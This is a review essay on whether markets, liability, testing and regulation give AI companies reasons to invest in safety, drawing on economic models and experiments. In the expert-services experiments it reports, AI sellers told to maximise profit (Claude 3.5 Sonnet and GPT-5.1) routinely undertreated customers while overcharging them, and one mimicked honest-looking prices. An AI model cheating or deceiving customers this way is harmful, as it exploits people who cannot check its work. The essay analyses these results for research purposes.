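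Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the standard result that companies will make safe products if customers want them and can recognise them. They doubt that customers can recognise a safe AI system. People's knowledge of its expected harm is "likely to be quite limited on average", since even experts struggle to explain the decisions of a neural network, the kind of software behind modern AI. Judging a system by its accidents after release is a bad plan if one accident might be irreversible. The company may not know how safe its system is either. If it is overconfident, it will spend too little on safety even when its customers would happily pay for more.

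Askell and colleagues also say that "harms caused by AI systems are likely to affect third parties", people who never bought the system and whom this diagnosis would leave out on its own. One of their examples is software that helps courts assess the risk posed by people awaiting trial. If it is biased, the harm falls on the accused rather than on the court that bought it. A court that knew all about the bias might still buy the software to save time.

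They are less convincing on disasters that harm nearly everyone. In a footnote, they suggest that a company won't treat such a disaster as an externality if it also harms the company or its customers, though the company may give it too little weight. This understates the problem, because each buyer's share of a worldwide harm is close to nothing.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, base their case for market governance on standardised disclosure. If every company reported its risks in the same format, buyers could compare them. This is a sensible answer to the information problem, but it does less when the people reading the reports don't bear the harm. An insurer that has to pay for attacks on strangers' computers will study a model's tendency to launch them. If no law makes anyone compensate the strangers, there is no liability to insure, and the customer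 has little reason to read the report.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes harm to third parties, giving the example of sexual images made without consent. This focus suits image generators well, but it leaves out users who pay for a chatbot's advice and can't spot its errors. Fining companies for harming outsiders wouldn't help those users.

### The race between companies

Askell and colleagues mainly argue that competition can push AI companies to skip safety work. Suppose two companies are racing for a market worth $100 million. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects $50 million. A company that alone skips safety work is faster and wins nine times out of ten, but it expects accidents to cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. It therefore expects $70 million, while its careful rival expects only $10 million, so each company is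 tempted to skip the work. If both skip it, their chances are even again and each expects $30 million, which is less than if both had been careful. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem and look for ways to help companies trust one another enough to cooperate.

Companies may bear none of the harm, either because customers never find out about it or because it falls on outsiders who can't sue. In that case, two careless companies expect $50 million each, the same as two careful ones, so they gain nothing from a safety agreement. If safety work costs anything, they would prefer no agreement, so cooperation between companies can't be relied on to prevent this kind of harm.

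If courts, customers and regulators raise the cost of carelessness from $20 million to $50 million, a company that skips safety work by itself expects $40 million. That is less than the $50 million it would get by being careful, so it no longer has an incentive to skip the work. Askell and colleagues explain the drug industry in much this way. Being first is also valuable there, but drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because law and the market make them bear more of the cost of failures. The race therefore seems to make the other two problems worse rather than replace them. In the earlier worked example, it raises the cost of safe behaviour, because a delay can cost a company far more than its engineers' time.

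Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better. The argument also assumes that companies care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case. All of them worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

### A developer and the firms that build on its model

Many of an AI developer's customers are companies that build its model into their own products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market with one developer, the provider, and several competing downstream firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies run their chatbots on the same language model. If a chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

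The agencies are the buyers here. They know how safe the AI model is, and they bear every accident cost in Tsoy's main model, which includes harm to travellers only to the extent that it becomes a cost to an agency.

Both the provider and the agencies can collect examples of good behaviour and train the model on them. With two letters changed from Tsoy's version, an agency's cost per booking is

cost = F + S / (k + n^ρ)^β

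Here n is the number of examples the provider collects, and k is the number the agency collects itself. F is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, S is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly accidents become rarer as the number of examples grows. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because general examples are worth less to a travel agency than its own. If ρ is a half, 10,000 examples from the provider help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but they help every agency at once. With S at $100 and β at 1, an agency that relies on those 10,000 examples alone has $1 of accident costs per booking from imperfect training. If it adds 100 examples of its own, that cost falls to 50 cents.

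An agency keeps collecting examples until one more would cost more than it saves. This sets a target for the total, and the agency makes up whatever the provider leaves undone. If the target is 200, the agency adds 100 when the provider's work is worth 100, and 50 when it is worth 150. The total stays at 200 unless the provider exceeds that by itself.

The provider invests in a safer model because it saves the agencies money, which lets the provider charge them more. But the provider negotiates the fees after it has paid for the training, and the agencies keep part of the saving. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $1 million and save each of ten agencies $150,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider could bargain for only half of that saving, it would get $750,000, which is less than the training would cost, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off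 paying for it jointly, but each negotiates separately.

When ρ is a half and the provider keeps half of the saving from a flat subscription, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. If the agencies make up the difference, the chatbots are no less safe, but money is wasted because ten agencies pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. The chatbots are less safe only if the provider's best contribution for the industry would have exceeded the agencies' own target.

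Competition between the agencies pushes in the other direction. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each agency trains its chatbot more than would maximise the industry's total profit. It would be a mistake to conclude that competition produces too much safety. Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers gain from their purchases, but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds this harm, and the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of it. (If training can't, the best level may fall, because a safer product is cheaper to supply and sells more, and every sale carries the harm that training cannot remove.)

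### When provider liability only raises fees

Suppose an agency pays the provider $5 per booking and expects another $3 in accident costs, and a new law makes the provider liable for $2 of the $3. In Tsoy's model, the fee rises to $7, so the agency still pays $8 and nobody invests more in safety. In Hay and Spier's model, by contrast, a user who bears less of the accident cost takes less care. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model because the provider and the agency bargain over the agency's own training as well as the fee. If the provider couldn't check that training, the division of liability would matter more.

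The result is different when the law imposes a cost that nobody was paying before, as liability for harm to outsiders would. New liability makes preventable accidents more expensive, which encourages investment in training, but it also adds costs that training cannot remove, which shrinks the market and with it the reward for investing. In Tsoy's formulas, the incentive depends on the preventable accident cost multiplied by the margin between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of supplying a perfectly trained product. If new liability raises the preventable accident cost by 50% and cuts the margin by 10%, the incentive rises by 35%. If it cuts the margin by 40% instead, the incentive falls by 10%. Liability for harm to outsiders therefore works best when better training can prevent the harm.

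The provider's motive also depends on the agencies being able to see what they are buying, since otherwise better training wouldn't raise the fee.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The cost formula is meant for smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, and it assumes the agencies can pay for them. An AI system that helped somebody start a pandemic would fit neither assumption.

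### Can a weak safety rule make AI less safe?

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that weak safety regulation can backfire. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system with some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies split in proportions they agree beforehand. The model appears to assume that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, and it doesn't account separately for harm to outsiders.

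In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the outcomes under three sets of rules if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
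| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer does some of the work because the specialist will add only 0.25. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach a safety level of 0.25 and earn half as much. Once the law requires 0.49 from the specialist, the developer can stop spending, and the specialist still complies because a tiny profit is better than none. Final safety drops slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. With the same equations, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.4 would lower it by a fifth.

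Strong rules on both companies work much better, doubling safety and leaving both companies with higher earnings than they had with no rule. The companies couldn't have reached this outcome by promising each other to try harder, because the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise unless the law made it binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

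Tsoy gets the opposite result for weak rules. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream firms never reduces anyone's investment, and it has no effect if it is below the level the firms would choose anyway. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Two differences between the models seem to matter most. Tsoy's agencies make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, whereas Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same 0.25 however little the developer has done. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fee after training the model, so its customers pay it less if it leaves them more work. Laufer and colleagues' developer has already secured half of the revenue by then, so it can shift work to the specialist without reducing its share.

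Which theoretical model is closer to reality depends on the contract. A developer that sells access for a fee looks more like Tsoy's provider, because customers will pay less for an AI model that needs a lot of extra work. A partnership with a fixed share of revenue is closer to the theoretical model in which weak rules backfire.

The backfire also requires a market that already rewards some safety. If customers pay nothing for safety, because they can't see it or because other people bear the harm, nobody supplies any without a rule in the basic version of Laufer and colleagues' model. A weak rule therefore can't reduce safety.

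### Harm that nobody can foresee

In both supply-chain models, somebody in the market pays for safety. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models harm that no buyer would pay to avoid. A single developer decides how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their effects on society are harder for both the developer and the buyers to predict. The harm, which might be fraud or political polarisation, grows with the number of users and affects everyone equally. Buyers are among the victims, but as with a global catastrophe, each of them ignores the harm when deciding whether to buy.

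The developer bears some of the harm too, but only as one person among many. Suppose an algorithm earns $1 million and harms 100 people equally, including the developer. The developer is a monopolist that charges buyers everything the algorithm is worth to them, so the algorithm's benefit to society is also $1 million. The algorithm is worth having if it does less than $1 million of harm in total, or $10,000 per person. Without intervention, the developer would keep selling it until its own share of the harm reached $1 million, when the total would be $100 million.

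Guerreiro and colleagues show that it isn't enough for a regulator to decide whether each algorithm needs testing and whether the developer may release it, because the developer still chooses what to build. Suppose a cautious project would bring $1 million in benefits and do no harm, while a riskier one would bring $1.2 million in benefits and do $900,000 of harm. Both deserve approval, since each does more good than harm. The developer picks the riskier project because it earns more, although society would be $700,000 better off with the cautious one.

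If the developer has to pay for all the harm to other people, its profit equals the algorithm's net benefit to society. It then makes the right decision at every stage, and no regulator has to approve anything. (This neat result relies on the monopoly. A developer that paid for all the harm but left some of the benefit with its customers would be too cautious.)

Full liability may be impossible to enforce, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that never has to pay more than its revenue. Suppose an algorithm would earn $1 million in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of doing $20 million of harm in each. The expected harm per period is $2 million, so society would want a small trial first. But the developer can lose only its $1 million of revenue, so it expects to pay $100,000 and releases the algorithm to everyone at once.

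The limit on liability stops mattering once the harm is known. If the harm exceeds the revenue, the developer would owe everything it earned, so it has no reason to keep selling. This is why compulsory testing works so well with limited liability. Testing prevents the developer from gambling on an algorithm whose harm is still unknown, and liability makes it withdraw a harmful one without an order from the regulator. The developer also chooses the right degree of novelty, because it now earns money only from algorithms that pass the trial. The combination falls short of the ideal when an algorithm is so familiar that testing it wastes time, but the loss from a short trial is small compared with the benefit of years of use.

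Testing can even justify more novel AI. In one numerical example, the unregulated developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the algorithm immediately. A planner acting for society would choose only 0.16 if it had to release without a test. If it could test first, it would choose 10.7, because it could abandon the algorithm if the test went badly.

This assumes that a trial on a tiny group of users reveals the harm perfectly. Suppose instead that the trial misses a harmful algorithm half the time. After a clean result, there is still about a 5% chance of $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is slightly more than the $1 million benefit. Holding the algorithm back would still be better for society, but the developer releases it because it expects to pay only about $53,000. If the harmful behaviour were as rare as in the earlier example, missing only half of harmful algorithms would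 be a good result for a trial.

In an online appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the result still holds when users harm themselves and overlook that harm when they buy. In this case, an unregulated developer that doesn't use its own product never tests or withdraws it, however bad the effects turn out to be. Compulsory testing with limited liability again comes close to the best outcome. The equations would be the same if users couldn't see the harm, but then publishing the test results might be enough.

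### Paying private regulators

Compulsory testing requires competent testers, but AI companies may prefer lenient ones. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how a government should pay the testers. They study "regulatory markets", a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check that the companies meet those targets.

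In this model, AI companies race much as Askell and colleagues describe. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize. If neglecting safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the companies as a group would be better off taking safety precautions when the risk of disaster exceeds a third. But without effective regulation, they tend to neglect safety unless the risk is at least about 78%.

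In the main example, a good regulator spends one unit of money more than a bad one and has a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a bad regulator never detects one. The government has 1.2 units to offer and can't tell the two apart, so it has to base payment on results. It could pay a bounty to regulators that catch unsafe companies, or it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive".

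The bounty fails because AI companies can see how thorough their regulator is and, within the range of risks that matters here, behave well only under a good one. A good regulator therefore catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the unit it spent. Regulators learn not to be thorough, and the companies become unsafe again. With the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment and comes out 0.2 ahead, while the bad one loses its payment because its companies misbehave.

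This model has no customers, so it can't show what happens when buyers are well or badly informed. Its basic measure of welfare is the AI companies' combined payoff, so the one-third threshold doesn't account for harm to everyone else. If a disaster would also kill outsiders, a 10% risk could be far too high, even though the companies would take it.

Bova and colleagues normally advise governments against paying regulators generously, because generous payments keep regulators strict when the risks are low, which slows companies down for little benefit. They make an exception when harm to others is large enough that reducing risk should come first. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good regulator loses money if companies act unsafely regardless of what it does, because it keeps the payment only if it catches both companies in a race, which it manages just 36% of the time. The payment would have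 to exceed about 2.8 units for good regulators to stay in business under those conditions.

The advantage of vigilant incentives over bounties comes from the regulators' profits, so it doesn't depend on whom a disaster would hurt. But it requires the government to eventually find out what a regulator missed. If a dangerous disposition stayed hidden from the government too, the bad regulator would keep its 1.2 units and the good one would have 0.2.

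## Experiments in which buyers cannot see quality

In the models so far, how well buyers can judge a product is an assumption. Experimenters can vary it and watch what people do. In most of the experiments below, participants earn less if they pick a bad AI system or a dishonest seller, and their choices harm nobody else, so concern for strangers does not affect what they choose.

### Good and bad systems in one pool

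In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) turned Akerlof's used-car market into a game with AI systems in place of cars. They recruited 330 people online, and each person made ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin photograph showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and a wrong one earned nothing.

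The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones ("lemons") 15% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% right on their own, earning an average of 16.5 coins per decision. Some participants faced three lemons among the ten systems, others six or nine. A fresh set of ten replaced the old one after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

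Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three. These high-scoring lemons represented AI that does well on tests but badly in use because it was trained on poor data. In a pool of four good systems and six lemons, the four good systems and two of the lemons had high scores, so choosing a high scorer still raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%.

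| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected coins per decision, picking blindly | Expected coins per decision, picking a high scorer | Decisions that participants delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 60% |
| 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 48% |
| 9 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 33% |

The coin figures follow from the accuracy rates. The last column pools the people who saw scores with those who saw only names, because the two groups delegated about equally often. Someone who expected 16.5 coins from working alone should have delegated everything when there were three lemons and nothing when there were nine. Participants did delegate less when there were more lemons, but by much less than they should have. Although they learned after every decision whether the answer was right, their guesses about the number of lemons hardly improved.

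The accuracy scores added about 36 coins over ten decisions when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six, or roughly one extra right answer. When there were nine, the gain was only eight coins, too small to distinguish from chance. The whole gain came from better choices among the AI systems. With six lemons, the scores made delegating a better choice than working alone, but people who saw them didn't delegate more often.

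A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons and could also see the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. Erlei and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in this group to delegate every decision, but the group delegated only 57.7% of decisions. This cost participants an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what full delegation would have earned, which implies that they got only about half of the decisions they made themselves right. They may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI whatever the screen showed, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

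When these participants delegated, the information let them avoid lemons almost every time, so a company with the best system would have won nearly all the business. But participants delegated much less often than the theory predicts, which also reduces the reward for building a good system. People with full information about a pool with nine lemons did about as well as people with imperfect scores for a pool with three. Improving the worst products may therefore help users as much as giving them better information.

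The participants' failure to learn is probably the most important result for AI safety. A lemon was wrong 85% of the time, and participants found out immediately. If people learn little from such obvious failures in 30 rounds, they have no realistic chance of learning from experience about a harmful tendency that appears once in 10,000 sessions. The encouraging result about scores is harder to apply, because the experimenters fixed the scores' reliability and sellers couldn't manipulate them. Sellers also couldn't respond by building better systems, so the experiment didn't test whether disclosure would improve what companies make.

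### Customers who cannot check an expert's work

Lemons in that experiment were merely inaccurate, whereas *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies sellers who know what a customer needs and can profit by providing something else. Four sellers compete for four customers, each of whom is equally likely to have a small or a big problem. Only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer gains 10 points minus the price if the treatment works, and loses the price if it doesn't. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.

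Without rules, a seller can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Erlei compares this case with two alternatives. Under "verifiability", customers can see which treatment they received, so sellers can charge only for that one. Under "liability", sellers must fix the problem, though they can still overcharge.

About 300 people played as sellers and another 300 as customers. Other customers faced sellers run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, instructed to earn as much as possible for a real person. One version of the AI had only the rules of the game. The other two also had records of earlier games, played either by AI systems or by people.

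With no rules, 66% of customers bought from human sellers and 44% to 50% bought from the AI. Customers were sensible to be more cautious with the AI, because it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, while roughly 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one customer. In the version trained on AI games, the higher price was 7, so a customer with a small problem gained 3 and one with a big problem lost 7, for an average loss of 2.

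| Rule | Sellers | Total earnings of four customers | Total earnings of four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| None | AI | −0.8 to 3.6 | 5.2 to 10.0 |
| Liability | Human | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Liability | AI | 7.6 to 13.7 | 6.1 to 12.4 |

A group of four customers who all stayed out of the market would have earned 6.4 in total. With no rules, customers facing AI sellers therefore did worse as a group than if the market hadn't existed, while the people behind the AI earned more than human sellers did. So a company had a financial reason to use an AI that cheats customers, even though the AI attracted fewer of them.

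Verifiability raised the earnings of customers facing AI sellers, but only to about 5 points between the four of them, still less than they would have had by staying out. It could also give them false confidence. The AI that had seen human games set prices of 4 and 8, which earned it 2 points on either treatment. Human sellers often set prices this way, and customers could reasonably take it as a sign that a human seller was honest, since cheating would not raise the seller's profit. The share of customers who bought rose to 67%, as high as for human sellers. But the AI had copied the prices without the honesty, and it still gave everyone the cheap treatment. Customers earned an average of 1 point, when honest service at those prices would have left them with 4.

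Liability closed the gap in trust between human and AI sellers. With it, 77% or 78% of customers bought, whether the seller was human or AI. It worked even though customers learned nothing more about the seller, as in Spence's theory of buyers who misjudge risk. But it didn't stop overcharging. Two of the three AI versions charged every customer 8 points, even for a treatment that cost 2.

This is good evidence that liability can solve an information problem, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Sellers in the game could not break the rule, and customers didn't have to discover a failure, prove who caused it or hire a lawyer. Erlei notes that enforcement is imperfect in real markets for expert services.

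### Publishing what the AI is for

Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and, in some versions of the experiment, choose its objective. Most were willing to delegate, and more did so when they could set the objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own earnings and maximising the combined earnings of seller and customer.

When customers could see the AI's objective, sellers whose AI served both sides took business from human sellers and from sellers with selfish AI. The market outperformed the all-human market and worked very well even with no other rules. These gains disappeared when the objective was hidden, because customers could not reward sellers for choosing the better AI and sellers still had an incentive to run a selfish one.

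The disclosure worked because customers who know the AI's objective can work out how it will behave and choose accordingly. Fixing a big problem properly creates 4 points of combined value (10 for the customer, less 6 in costs), while the cheap treatment destroys 2. An AI that maximises the total will therefore never leave a big problem unfixed. It may still overcharge, because a higher price only moves points from one person to the other.

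This experiment comes closest to a market in dispositions. It supports the claim that buyers will reward a better disposition when they can see it and benefit from it. But the customers relied on the experimenter, who did run each AI with the objective they were shown. A company could publish one set of instructions and use another, so somebody would have to check which it was using.

Even honest instructions don't guarantee how an AI seller will behave. In simulations where Claude also played the customers, Erlei told the AI sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer. Under verifiability, they still gave the cheap treatment in half of the cases where the customer had a big problem, which is worse than a buyer who had read the instructions would have expected.

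The objective that served customers well includes only the interests of the seller and the customer. If the cheapest way to fix a problem had harmed a neighbour, an AI with this objective would have chosen it, and publishing the objective would not have helped the neighbour. Experiments in which third parties are harmed test how customers respond in such cases.

### AI agents as customers

Customers might do better if an AI agent shopped for them, since it can compare offers without tiring and may know as much as the seller. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the same market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every role.

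When the agents met only once and no rules applied, customers almost never bought, except when sellers had instructions to maximise combined earnings. Those sellers set prices so low that they lost money. Under a liability rule, every customer bought.

In other simulations, the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and within a few rounds almost all the customers were buying, even from self-interested sellers who planned to undertreat almost everyone with a big problem. The customer agents focused on low prices and largely ignored what the prices implied about the sellers' incentives. Low prices compensated customers for some of the cheating but did not stop it.

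When sellers were self-interested, customers did worse if they could recognise sellers, even though this let them avoid any that had cheated before. Over 16 rounds, customers earned a total of 55 points when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they couldn't. They could have earned 102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' total earnings from 103 to 184. Because the effect changed direction between the two kinds of seller, these results are a poor basis for relying on reputation.

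In the human experiments by Dulleck and colleagues, on which the simulation is based, sellers undertreated 73% of customers with big problems. That fell to 64% when customers could recognise sellers and to 36% when they could also verify the treatment. Self-interested AI sellers undertreated between 97% and 100% of such customers under all these conditions, while AI sellers instructed to be fair or to maximise combined earnings never undertreated more than 13%. The AI sellers' honesty therefore depended much more on their instructions than on whether customers could recognise them or verify the treatment, which had almost no effect.

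This makes the information problem look more serious for AI sellers than for human ones, because the results depend heavily on an instruction that customers don't normally see. But these are simulations in which no person gains or loses anything, and a single model acted as both buyer and seller. A more capable shopping agent might understand the sellers' incentives and avoid the worst sellers.

### Expecting an AI to choose as we would

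Customers in all these markets have reason to suspect that a seller is bad. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studies people who may not suspect that an AI's choices differ from those of humans. Participants made economic choices involving risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategic games. They then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if they came close.

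In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People also expected the AI to share their tastes, so someone who chose a risky option tended to predict that the AI would too. They expected other people to share their tastes about as much, but their predictions about other people were considerably more accurate. People with more experience of AI were no better at predicting its choices.

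He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this can lead people to delegate too much, and how a better AI can leave them worse off. Suppose a user's loss from delegating is the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the user's preferred choice, but the user sees only half the gap. A user who does the work without the AI loses 10. If the gap is 8, the user expects to lose 16 by delegating (the square of 4), so the user does the work and loses 10. A new version of the AI narrows the gap to 6. The user now expects to lose 9 and delegates, but actually loses 36, which is 26 more than with the old version.

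By similar logic, people with very unusual preferences may be safer than people with slightly unusual ones. Both groups underestimate how much the AI's preferences differ from their own. Those with slightly unusual preferences assume the AI roughly shares them and delegate when they shouldn't, while those with very unusual preferences still see enough of a difference not to delegate.

This mistake undermines voluntary disclosure. Unravelling works only if buyers treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, and buyers who already believe that an AI will choose as they would don't. They also won't pay extra for a certificate that confirms what they think they know. An information problem can therefore persist even if the seller deceives no one, and buyers may see no reason to read a label until they learn that their belief is wrong.

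GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. But He and colleagues think users' tendency to project their own tastes onto AI will last longer, because people who disagree with one another can't all be right about what the same AI will do.

### Right reasons and right decisions

Accuracy and honest service are simpler qualities than a disposition. Two AI advisors may make the same recommendation for different reasons, and those reasons may help predict what each would do later. Would buyers care about the reasons if they could see them?

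Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors. For example, a person who puts family before career might be considering a promotion. One advisor tells her to turn it down to be with her children, so both its reason and its recommendation fit her values. Another tells her to turn it down so that she stays free for a bigger offer later. The third appeals to her love for her children but tells her to take the job, since the money will help her care for them.

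When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, 31% to the one that shared both, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision. At first sight, people seem to value shared reasons so highly that they prefer an advisor that disagrees with their decision.

This result is less striking given the options participants had. Two of the three advisors always recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, so people who wanted that recommendation could split their choices between two advisors. Participants chose one of those two 60% of the time, and chose an advisor with matching reasons 71% of the time. Picking at random would have produced 67% in both cases. When the recommendation was the same, matching reasons made no detectable difference (31% against 29%). The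 study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people will reward an AI for having the right reasons.

Park and colleagues also inferred the "right" decision from a questionnaire. A woman who puts family first may still want the promotion, or may want to hear the best argument for it before she says no. The researchers suggest that people sometimes look for alternatives when they ask for advice, but they didn't test whether that explains the choices.

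Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would do. The preference for an advisor with the right reasons but the opposing decision disappeared, and no advisor was reliably more popular than another. Participants chose to use none of them 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both involved the same six tasks, which ranged from answering an apology to screening job applicants.

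These choices were hypothetical, but they resemble those of participants in the lemons experiment who could identify a good AI system and still did much of the work themselves. People with stronger value priorities were also less willing to let an advisor draft a message. The third with the strongest priorities declined 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. If people with strong priorities would also pay the most for an AI that shares them, companies may be losing the customers who would give them a reason to build one.

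## Experiments and surveys in which other people bear the harm

Customers in those experiments risked only their own money. When a product visibly harms somebody else, sales of a safer version depend on how much buyers care about the victim. The worked example near the start assumed that they care a tenth as much about the victim as about themselves. Economists have measured something close to this in the laboratory and found a tenth to be about right, but people behave very differently in other settings.

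### A harmless product at a higher price

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a small experimental market in which purchases could harm bystanders. An earlier paper with the same title, Bartling and Weber (2013), describes the first experiments, which took place in Zurich. Six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders each start with 100 points. Each seller can offer one unit of a product that is worth 50 points to any buyer. The harmful version costs nothing to make, but each sale makes a bystander lose 60 points. The harmless version costs the seller 10 points. Sellers choose a version and a price. Buyers then enter in random order, see the remaining offers, and buy one unit or none.

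A point was worth about 25 cents, so a purchase could cost a bystander $15, and preventing that loss cost $2.50. Each group played 24 rounds, one of which counted for payment. Participants could not build reputations because the screen never identified them.

Buyers chose the harmless version in 44% of purchases. That share started at 50%, soon fell slightly, and then stayed between 42% and 46%. If everyone were selfish, buyers would choose only the harmful version, at a price of zero. Each sale of the harmful version leaves the group 10 points worse off, while each sale of the harmless version leaves it 40 points better off. The harmless version sold for 2.7 points more than the harmful one in the first six rounds and 4.8 points more in the last six. It cost 10 points more to make, so by the end buyers and sellers were each paying about half of the extra cost.

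Bartling and Weber used these choices to estimate how buyers weighed a bystander's money against their own. The average buyer minded losing one point about as much as a bystander losing 11.3, which puts the concern for others, a, at about 0.09. On that estimate, he would pay about 5 points, roughly the premium in the late rounds, to prevent a bystander from losing 60, but he wouldn't pay the full 10. The harmless version sold as well as it did partly because sellers absorbed some of its cost.

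In the worked example, safe behaviour cost $10 and prevented $30 of harm, or $3 for each dollar spent, and a buyer with this much concern would pay $2.65 for it. In the Zurich experiment, each point spent on safety saved a bystander six points, twice the return in the example, yet more than half of the purchases still harmed someone.

Behaviour also varied widely around the average. In the second half of the experiment, 23% of buyers never bought the harmless version when they had a choice, and 29% always did. Among sellers, 24% never offered it and 26% always did. Concerned buyers kept the harmless version on sale but didn't drive the harmful one off the market.

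### Competition and hidden harm

In another version, Bartling and Weber added two more sellers. Prices fell, but the harmless share was 54%, compared with 44% with fewer sellers, a difference that could be due to chance. Lower prices left buyers with more to spend, which may have made them a little more generous. This result is mildly reassuring about price competition between AI companies, but it is less informative about a race between them, because no seller in this market gained anything by being first.

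In two further versions, buyers saw only prices unless they pressed a button to learn which products were harmful. They pressed it 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost one point. Those who didn't look almost always bought a harmful product. Yet the overall share of harmless products fell only to about 40% in both versions, and this drop could again be due to chance. It seems that the people who cared about the harm mostly looked, and that many of those who didn't look would have bought the harmful product anyway.

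So making the harm easier to see would have helped the bystanders very little. The theory predicts this for harm to outsiders, and it contrasts with the experiment in which customers rewarded AI sellers for a published objective that served the customers themselves. When looking cost a point, the estimated concern for bystanders fell from about 0.09 to 0.04, though part of that drop may have come from buyers not knowing what they were buying rather than caring less.

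A buyer in Zurich could get a certain answer by pressing one button. Finding out whether an AI agent tends to attack strangers' computers takes far more effort and the answer is much less certain, so presumably fewer buyers would bother. Hidden harm may therefore reduce what buyers pay for safety, both because they can't tell which system is safer and because they have an excuse not to ask.

### Does trading itself make people care less?

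Armin Falk and Nora Szech had reported in 2013 that people in markets were less willing to give up money to save the life of a mouse than people deciding alone, and that experience of trading made this worse. Bartling and Weber point out that every trade in that experiment killed a mouse, so a buyer who cared could only refuse to trade. Their own market lets him pay extra instead. (The mouse experiment may be the better comparison for some AI products. A customer who wants a sexual image of a real person has no harmless version to buy.)

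Bartling and Weber measured the effect of the market in Zurich by giving a separate group the same choices, described as ways of dividing money among three participants, with no mention of prices or products. This group chose the harmless option 54% of the time, compared with 44% in the market. The difference was not statistically significant, although estimates for individual buyers suggested that the market lowered their concern somewhat.

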